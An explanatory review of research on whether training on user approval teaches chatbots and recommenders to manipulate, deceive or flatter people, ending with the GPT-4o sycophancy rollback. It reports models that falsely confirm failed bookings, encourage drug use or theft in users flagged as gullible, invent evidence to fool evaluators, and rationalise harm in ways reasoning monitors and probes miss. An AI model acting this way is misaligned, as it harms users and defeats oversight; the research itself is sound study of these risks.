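The best-of-N test is stronger evidence because it tests a prediction. The team split the prompts by which kind of reply the scores favoured, then sampled N new replies to each prompt from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and less common on the others. A version of the model tuned with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the instruction-tuned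 one. These results are relevant to whether feedback training causes a tactic. But agreeing with a factual mistake isn't necessarily manipulative, and nobody measured whether the replies changed a person's mind.

The theory also suggests a way to isolate the cause. Subtracting the right amount from the score of every agreeing reply cancels the increase. In the muscle example, subtracting 0.5 returns agreement to 30%. A developer could compare a model trained with this penalty to one trained without it. However, the penalty depends on a reliable detector of agreement, and training may favour replies that agree in ways the detector misses.

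### When the person who asks also rates

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement with a user's mistake. A rater may prefer the reply that seems kinder to the user, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and prefer the reply that seems correct. If shared beliefs matter much, feedback should be most biased when users rate replies to their own prompts, because they hold any misconceptions the prompts express. The researchers therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings of replies to their own prompts, such as thumbs-up data, produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than training on independent raters' judgements.

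Researchers could test this by asking prompt authors and independent raters to judge the same pairs of replies. The mixed-pair statistic should be higher for the authors. To find out why, researchers could split the independent raters by whether they share the author's mistaken belief. If only those who share it favour agreement, shared belief explains the bias, but if the others favour agreement too, kindness plays a part. If authors favour agreement more than raters who share their belief, the extra bias could come from their personal stake in the answer. Finally, developers would train one reward model on each set of ratings and tune a copy of the same starting model against each.

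### Changing people so that they approve more

So far the raters' tastes have been fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models a person whose beliefs, emotions and preferences determine the reward for an action and can be altered by the system's actions. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them. He rates the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. The sum of his ratings reaches +100 at the third theory, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them has an incentive to convert him if it can show him at least three, even though Bob would have wanted to see none before he was converted.

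The 2024 paper also proves a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the system can permanently change a person. If the changed person would give higher ratings in the long run than the system could ever get from the original person, then making the change is worthwhile for the system over a long enough horizon.

One possible remedy, holding the system to the preferences Bob had at the start, creates a different problem that Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, the system will keep him a believer and pull him back if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks rewarding influence that people would object to or is impractically cautious. One objective permits influence only if every possible version of the person would prefer it to having no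 system at all, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) formalize the causal-diagram check from the previous section. Roughly, a system has an instrumental control incentive on a person's opinion if its decision would still affect its reward when it acted only through that opinion. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the opinion to the reward. Such a path means that the incentive exists for at least some ways of filling in the diagram's numbers, but it doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

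A recommender that is rewarded for clicks can change users' opinions through the posts it shows, and so change what they click on later. To remove the incentive to do this, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Training a chatbot against a frozen reward model is similar. Nothing the chatbot writes during that run can change how the reward model scores responses, though the chatbot can still exploit the scoring. But the incentive can return if the company later collects ratings from users whose preferences the chatbot has changed. Carroll and colleagues note that periodic retraining may not free a person from lock-in, because someone whose preferences have already changed may ask for more of the same.

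*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a practical difficulty with relying on users' original preferences. People also change on their own, and a recommender with an outdated model of someone who has since become interested in politics will rarely offer them political articles. The paper also explains that manipulating users differs from tampering with a reward function because the function still counts clicks as its designers intended, while the system changes the people who click. Several safeguards for reward functions therefore don't apply to user manipulation.

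### What simulated recommenders learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different choice from the one it would have learned in a world where recommendations could not change preferences. Nobody can run that comparison on real people, but a simulation could provide both worlds. In their own simulation, they instead judged tampering by the pattern of recommendations.

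Each simulated user received 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Based on social media studies, the researchers designed the simulation so that articles from the opposing side made users more partisan. The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each choice will lead to.

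With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. For the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom it could not polarize, mostly got what they already liked. The recommender used the same strategy on types of users that were not in its training.

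The polarizing strategy brought little advantage. A crude alternative, which recommended articles at random for the first ten and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks per article, collected a similar number of clicks. The learning algorithm still arrived at the polarizing strategy each time the researchers retrained it. A developer therefore can't assume that a system won't manipulate users just because manipulation gains little.

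*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders with different planning horizons on simulated users. These users drifted toward preferences that the available content would satisfy, and users with certain preferences were easier to engage because their choices were more predictable. A recommender trained to maximize engagement over the whole interaction drove users strongly toward one set of preferences. A recommender trained only on the next choice had a much weaker effect in the same direction.

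The long-horizon recommender got more engagement than the short-horizon one (7.49 against 5.71), but its recommendations were worth less by users' initial preferences (−0.08 against 1.99). The team then trained a long-horizon recommender that also had to score well on users' initial preferences and on those they would have developed under random recommendations. Its value by users' initial preferences rose to 6.21, but engagement fell to 5.28, about 30% less than without the restriction. A company competing for users' time might not accept that loss of engagement.

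The team also tried to predict preference shifts before deployment, using a model trained on records of past choices. The predictions correctly ranked the restricted recommender above the unrestricted one, but they overestimated the value of the unrestricted one by users' initial preferences, at 1.28 instead of −0.08.

Both simulations were designed so that the system could benefit from changing users' preferences. The results are evidence that ordinary learning algorithms can find such an opportunity, but not that real people's preferences shift as easily as those of the simulated users. The recommenders also had only a few options, whereas a chatbot can write anything. This gives a chatbot more ways to influence people but makes any one strategy harder to find by trial and error.

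### Can training on single replies reward slow influence?

In standard chatbot training, unlike in these simulations, a rater or reward model scores a single reply, and the algorithm credits only that reply. If Monday's conversation makes the employee more receptive on Friday, Monday's reply earns no reward for that. Training on approval could then teach a chatbot to flatter but not to make someone gradually more receptive over weeks. The best-known training experiments don't contradict this, because Williams and colleagues used simulated conversations of only one or two turns. They also note that current methods maximize only short-term outcomes.

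Influence can also happen within a single reply. A rater reads the whole reply before judging it, so the beginning can affect how they judge the rest. Carroll and colleagues (2024) liken standard RLHF to an objective under which the person judges everything that came before from their final state of mind. Under that objective, converting Bob is rewarded in a single step, because the converted Bob does the rating. Chatbots might do something similar by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

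A short horizon can even encourage some kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, and a system that optimizes only one step ahead doesn't account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Likewise, a chatbot trained on whether users were still satisfied after six months might learn to be more careful about encouraging them to quit their jobs.

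Selecting models by user retention could also reward slow influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that an incentive can be hidden when a behaviour would improve performance but the learning process can't detect this. Training on immediate reward is supposed to hide the incentive to change users. Krueger et al. tested whether selection reveals such an incentive, using a game in which each learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now, but cooperating raises the next payoff by a full point.

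Learners trained only on immediate reward almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then trained many of them side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, cooperation often took over, even though each learner was still trained only on immediate reward. In a toy news recommender, where showing people a topic increased their interest in it, the same kind of selection improved accuracy sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further.

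A company that chose between chatbots by how many users return after a month would select in a similar way. If each user stays with one version during the test, that version benefits when it changes them in ways that make them more likely to return. The selection pressure would be much weaker than in the experiments, where selection could happen every few steps. Krueger and colleagues also studied very small learners, so their results show only that selecting for retention could reward slow influence in a chatbot. Moving learners between copies of the game, so that one learner's investment benefited another, greatly reduced the effect there but did not work well in the news simulation.

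They also found that training can reward slow influence without selection. In the same game, a Q-learner that counted only immediate reward still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it was. User feedback could mislead chatbot training in a similar way. If months of flattery have made some users like it more, they will give more thumbs-up to each flattering reply, and training will credit each new reply with the effect of all the earlier ones.

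Memory makes this more plausible, because a chatbot that keeps notes on users can treat each user consistently across conversations. Memory can also increase sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement, though not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model builds poor profiles. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots with persistent memory, includes questions about things the user never told the chatbot, to test whether it answers as if the user had.

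*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that when a user objected for ten turns, models became more likely to adopt the user's side of a debate. In conversations about personal goals, they moved toward what the user wanted at the moment and neglected the long-term goal. Ordinary personalization did not significantly increase either tendency, but objections in highly personal language did.

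A model might also become more agreeable just because a conversation is long. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a comparison that can separate the effect of length from the effect of knowing about the user. About 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of conversation precede each of 3,298 test questions. In some conditions the conversation is a fixed series of mathematics and science questions that reveals nothing about the user, and in others it is specific to the user. The model receives a user profile in half of the conditions.

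These studies all test finished models and measure how much the model adapts to the user. They suggest that memory can help a chatbot exploit what a user already likes. They don't address whether the chatbot also changes the user, or whether training rewarded it for doing so.

The most direct way to reward slow influence is to train on whole conversations. Multi-turn reinforcement learning can credit an early message for an outcome many messages later. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a version for customer conversations, where the outcome might be a completed task, a resolved issue or a purchase. The objection about single replies doesn't apply to such a system, because training can reinforce an early compliment if it makes a purchase more likely ten messages later.

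*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) examined this kind of training on agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. The agents improved mainly by sustaining long sequences of actions and recovering from errors, rather than by taking consistently better individual steps. The paper did not study influence on users, but if the same holds for persuasion, a chatbot could become better at steering people over a whole conversation without any single message looking more manipulative than before.

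## Training experiments that looked for learned manipulation

Several research teams have trained language models on feedback and then checked whether the models had learned to manipulate or mislead people. In the most direct of these experiments, Williams and colleagues studied what a chatbot would learn if some of its users rewarded bad advice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the test situations. Its instructions did not ask it to manipulate anyone.

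### Learning from simulated thumbs

In each round, the chatbot held 160 conversations with users played by a second language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the ten best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the ten worst as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them with KTO, and began the next round with the updated model. They derived the thumbs from ratings because language models were very bad at playing users who only occasionally click a thumb. Another model had written about 130,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice and could not memorize which reply each user liked.

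In therapy-talk, one of the four conversation settings, users told a counselling chatbot about a temptation such as drinking, theft or violence, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage these users without mentioning the consequences. One simulated user, a pharmacist who spent much of her salary on lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medicine from the pharmacy and replacing it when she won. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

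In booking-assistance, users wanted a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see this and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it asked for more details as if it had not tried yet, or talked the user out of the plan, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

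In the action-advice setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking or gambling online. A language model estimated how likely each user was to go ahead after reading the chatbot's reply. The simulation then gave users who went ahead a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Training therefore rewarded the chatbot for changing what users did, as with the system that gained by converting Bob. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, since harmful choices do not reliably put people in a good mood.

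In political-questions, users asked about a contested topic in a way that revealed their opinions. The model often agreed with them even before training, and after training it also endorsed the most extreme views.

Agreeing with someone's politics is sycophancy, and a false booking confirmation is deception. The omitted risks and the praise for stealing medicine are closer to the working definition of manipulation, because they make it harder for a person to understand a decision they are about to make.

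These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the algorithm could discover them only through random variation in the chatbot's replies. A simpler method that imitates the best-rated conversations gave similar results more slowly. The habits also carried over to other settings to some extent, and the model trained on action-advice lied about bookings when the researchers tested it in the booking setting. Training on conversations of up to ten turns did not make the habits noticeably worse, but it was so unstable that the result is weak evidence about slow influence.

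### Why targeting a few users pays

In the first runs, every simulated user was gameable, meaning the chatbot could get good feedback from them with a reply that harmed them. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy-talk, since many people who confide in a counsellor would rather hear a hard truth, so they added users who rated harmful encouragement badly. The chatbot could read notes about each user, as a product with memory could, and the notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice.

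A small calculation shows why. Suppose honest replies earn 1 from ordinary users and 0 from gameable ones, while manipulative replies earn −1 from ordinary users and 1 from gameable ones. With 2% gameable users, the average scores are

always honest: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

always manipulative: 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 1 = −0.96

manipulative only with gameable users: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.00

Targeting gets the highest average approval because it gives each user the reply that user rates higher. This would be true even if only one user in a million were gameable. The gain over honesty is only 0.02 points, so a developer watching that average would hardly notice it. But training adjusts the chatbot's replies to particular kinds of conversation, and in conversations with gameable users the gain is one point.

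The calculation assumes that the chatbot can identify gameable users. If it can only estimate a probability q that a user is gameable, an honest reply earns 1 − q on average and a manipulative one earns 2q − 1, so manipulation earns more only when q is above two thirds. Raising q from 2% to two thirds takes a cue that is 98 times as common among gameable users as among others. The researchers' notes about gullibility were such a cue. For a subtler tactic that ordinary users barely minded and gave 0.9, a cue only about five times as common among gameable users would be enough.

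Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. When the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the chatbot learned to manipulate the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may at first be extra careful with someone described as gullible. In another test there were no notes and both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out who was gameable from what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others. Because gameable users were so common, a weak cue was enough for manipulation to be rewarded overall, and many ordinary users received harmful replies by mistake.

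### Safeguards and benchmarks

To prevent the harm, the researchers tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data, but this did not reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. They also tried having a separate language model read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. This filtering often helped, but no version worked well in every setting. In therapy-talk, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, yet the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline conversations that remained. In booking-assistance, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, which the filter was worse at recognizing.

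Standard tests mostly failed to detect any change. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two sycophancy tests, which check whether a model's answers and feedback shift to match a user's stated opinion, and a test that counts toxic sentence completions. Scores often hardly moved, even for models trained entirely on gameable users, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the starting model. The test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour, which may explain these results. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harm in therapy-talk, so a developer who relied on the scores would have wrongly concluded that the safeguard had worked.

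### The models' written reasoning

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent in the written reasoning of a therapy-talk model trained on a population in which 10% of users were gameable. The model had written no reasoning during training, but afterwards the researchers told it to plan each reply in a private scratchpad and to keep asking itself why it wanted what it wanted.

The researchers then gave the model two versions of the same user, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and wondered whether a small dose would get him through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that it had to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy" and that the drug would help him feel worthy and hopeful. It then told him to take the drug. When the notes described him as open to other ways of handling stress,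 the model reasoned about the danger of relapse and offered to help him find alternatives.

The model's reasoning rarely contained explicitly harmful motives. It nearly always justified bad advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the facts of the case, and almost never led the model to withhold the advice. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning), by analogy with people who construct elaborate arguments for what they already want to do. When asked in general terms whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, the same model answered that it never is.

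This is weak evidence of intent. A model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its reply. The researchers also describe their scratchpad instructions as very extreme, and say they used them because milder ones produced shallow, vague reasoning. The scratchpad can also change the behaviour under study. In booking-assistance, the trained model usually invented a successful booking when it replied directly, but with a scratchpad it gave no false details and did not mention the error.

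The comparison between the two restaurant owners is more useful, and it doesn't depend on trusting the model's reasoning. Only the notes differed, so they must have caused the change in advice. A monitor that read the reasoning traces for signs of malice would have missed most of these cases, because the traces were full of concern for the user.

### Other models and training methods

Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) varied the models more systematically, training 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of therapy-talk, action-advice and political-questions. Half the users were gameable, and a language model again supplied the ratings. The researchers measured how much more harmful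 or sycophantic each model became with gameable users than with others.

Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy-talk (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in action-advice (+0.81) and political-questions (+0.72). A correlation of −1 would mean that every larger model exploited these users less than every smaller one. Eleven models are too few for precise figures, but the difference in direction is unlikely to be noise.

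Further tests traced the reversal to features of the settings, such as whether the instructions cast the chatbot as a therapist and whether it had to infer that a user was gameable. In therapy-talk, the notes identified gameable users, and larger models found harmless replies that these users also rated highly. In the other two settings, the chatbot could identify gameable users only from how they wrote. Larger models are presumably better at this, which would help them exploit users as well as serve them.

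Eshuijs and colleagues also asked whether safety benchmarks could predict, before training, which models would learn to manipulate users. Most could not, but the sycophancy benchmark was an exception in action-advice, where models that scored as less sycophantic before training later exploited gameable users less.

The training method also mattered. Williams and colleagues kept the highest-rated conversations out of 160, so a harmful reply that the starting model almost never gives could still enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several replies to the same message and reinforces the better ones. A tactic that the starting model uses in 1% of its replies has an 80% chance of appearing in 160 conversations, but only a 5% chance of appearing among five replies to one message. Safety training that makes a tactic rare therefore gives more protection under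 GRPO. This agrees with the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues, in which a behaviour's growth depends on how common it is at the start.

### What simulated feedback can and cannot show

These experiments show that ordinary training algorithms can teach a model to exploit a flaw in its feedback. However, the researchers built in the flaw themselves. They told the language model playing a gameable user what that user wanted to hear, so its ratings are not evidence of how many real people would reward the same reply. Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority is enough, and that a few real users could plausibly give this kind of feedback. That is a reasonable answer about the number of users, but the calculation above also depends on how easily those users can be distinguished from others and how strongly everyone else objects. A simulation can't measure either of these, or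 any effect on real people's decisions.

Simulated users may differ from real ones in ways that nobody thinks to check. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), models revised their answers with and without access to feedback. The revisions that used feedback fixed the targeted problems more often. But when a model fixed a problem only because of the feedback, language models acting as judges frequently preferred the answer that still had the problem. The study was about answer quality, not manipulation, but it suggests that a model playing a user can miss things real users care about. Real users might punish a tactic that simulated users reward, or reward something no simulation includes. For example, Meta's users sent hearts when the chatbot said goodbye, which few people designing a simulated user would have thought to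 include.

No published experiment appears to have repeated this kind of test with real users' feedback. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly deploying such a chatbot and collecting ratings would be very expensive and, in settings such as drug use, possibly unethical. Meta's heart experiment remains the closest substitute, but it did not test for manipulation. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes a change that could make such experiments more informative. The reward model predicts several interpretable user behaviours over different periods, rather than one positive reaction, so developers can see which behaviour accounts for the score and reward or penalize it separately.

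### Misleading human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model affects people, though the people were hired evaluators rather than users. The researchers chose two tasks with known correct answers so that they could distinguish answers that were correct from answers that only seemed correct. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a solution to a coding problem.

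Both models had about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the team trained one version against a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. The team had too few human judgements of programs to build a reward model for the coding task, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

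Thirty-five freelancers then judged answers from before and after training. They could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more money for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved of their output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. The team measured how misleading the models were by taking problems that a model got wrong both before and after training and counting how often evaluators accepted the wrong output as correct. On the reading task, this false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialized reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators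 worked at least as hard after training, using the full three minutes on the reading task and writing slightly more tests for the programs.

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or drifted into supporting the other answer. After training, they were consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics and quotations. The programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, and incorrect programs passed evaluators' tests more often.

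Wen and colleagues also trained versions that earned a reward only for being correct. These became more accurate, and their false-positive rates rose much less, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the misleading arguments.

The team then tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect the behaviour. Earlier researchers had built such a probe to detect a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. On the sleeper agent, when given one flawed and one sound program, the probe ranked the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time. On the model that had learned from the flawed reward, it did little better than guessing, even after the researchers tuned it. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent has two modes that leave different traces in its internal activity, while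 a model that writes plausible programs may not represent its failures as failures.

### The re-examination

A later check of the code casts doubt on what caused these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) were trying to build on the experiment when they noticed that the trained reading model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. They report this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR. Carroll was also one of the two lead researchers on the experiments with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

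They found two serious problems in the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could usually do little except guess and argue well.

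Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. As the reward rose, accuracy now rose too, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near the 50% that guessing would achieve.

They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs suggests it wasn't the only cause. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The newer model or the reasoning step must also have made a difference. Each run with full passages took about three days on eight high-end processors, and the team didn't run the test that would have separated their effects.

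The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators struggled to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model, retrain with the specialized reward model, or repeat any of the human evaluations.

The critics object to the claim that the behaviour came from a standard training process. They see the experiment as closer to the sleeper agent, a model with a fault that researchers built in deliberately. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that production systems trained on user feedback have already misled people because of it.

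The original authors replied that the limits were deliberate. They noted that human evaluators often can't check a long source in the time they have, and that judges in earlier research had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help in checking an argument, which the reward models lacked. They also point out that the 2024 paper mentions neither limit.

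Both sides can be partly right. The false-positive rates still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models than from the untrained ones, but the re-examination suggests a narrower cause. Training produced misleading arguments when the model often could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it. Well-run training on reading questions should avoid those conditions, but they may be common when people ask for advice that nobody can check at the time.

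### Training on harmless persuasion

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested two ways, other than training on feedback, that a model might come to persuade people unasked. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and adapted a benchmark of 600 claims by removing its instruction to persuade. The claims range from ordinary facts to conspiracy theories and calls for violence. A simulated user doubts a claim, and an LLM judge decides whether the model tries to convince the user of it.

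The first method was activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, without retraining it. The researchers used patterns associated with being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and one built from examples of persuasion. The steered models took on the intended traits but did not consistently try to persuade people more often.

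The second method was fine-tuning. The team took a collection of arguments on uncontroversial topics, removed the 280 that used deception, and trained the model on the remaining thousand or so. The rate at which the model tried to persuade users rose from 23% to 59% for conspiracy theories, from 25% to 33% for claims in favour of weakening human control over AI, and from 0% to 4% for plainly harmful claims. In one case, the fine-tuned model told a user who condemned kidnapping and torture that they might sometimes be necessary.

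This is only a partial case of a model learning to persuade without being trained to, because its developers would have trained it on more than a thousand examples of persuasion. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings might never see an example labelled as persuasion. The surprise is that the habit spread to topics the examples didn't cover. However, users in the benchmark stated an opinion on a specific claim, much as the training examples began with one, so the test may have prompted the model to produce another argument.

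An attempt to persuade isn't necessarily manipulation. Before any fine-tuning, the model tried to persuade doubtful users of ordinary facts 91% of the time, as a good teacher would. The benchmark also misses attempts to argue a user out of a claim. Chang and colleagues tested only one model and one collection of arguments, and did not check the judge's labels against human ones. Their result is a reason to test a model's behaviour on harmful topics after training it for legitimate persuasion, such as selling products, but it isn't evidence about feedback training.

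### Training to win customers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied models whose developers do want them to persuade. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message that most of these people preferred. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict what each simulated person thought about the two messages.

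El and Zou asked the models for persuasive messages but told them to stay truthful. An LLM judge compared the messages with the source material and looked for false or harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before training and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
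| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. El and Zou emphasize relative increases, which can sound dramatic when the starting rate is low. Their most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, amounts to about three more posts per hundred. One such post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Llama's posts became more accurate with training, which El and Zou acknowledge as an exception.

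Winning and misleading are also less closely linked than the idea of a bargain suggests. After training with the simpler method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 57%, from roughly 9 to 15 pitches in 1,024. Yet it gained almost no extra sales, as its pitches beat those of the untrained model only 50.08% of the time.

These models only partly fit the main question, because their developers asked for persuasion and rewarded it. The false claims are still an unrequested by-product, since they went against an explicit instruction. The experiment is therefore more relevant to chatbots that companies tune to sell or campaign than to general assistants that learn to steer people when their developers only wanted them to be liked.

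El and Zou also ran one test with real people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with the second method, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The judge had found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of that model's pitches. Even if all of those pitches had won their comparisons, they would have raised the model's share only about 1.3 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. Most of the advantage must have come from other changes in the writing, so the test does not show that the false claims persuaded anyone.

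## Products optimized for approval and engagement

Companies have been training chatbots on the reactions of real users for several years. Outsiders can study each new release as a natural experiment, comparing what happened before and after a change that nobody staged for research. These cases involve real users, whose absence is the main weakness of experiments with simulated feedback. But companies test new versions to learn whether people like them or use them more, so their records rarely show whether a version manipulated anyone.

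### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI updated it by testing many small changes to its training separately and then combining them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists better use of user feedback, memory, and fresher data among the changes in the April update. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the existing signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.

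The new model generally did well on fixed sets of test prompts, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each candidate before launch, and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch review had no specific test for sycophancy.

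*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), first published in The New York Times, describes the decision in more detail, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety, then tested those on users. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate users. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

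The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

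OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, the company added that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

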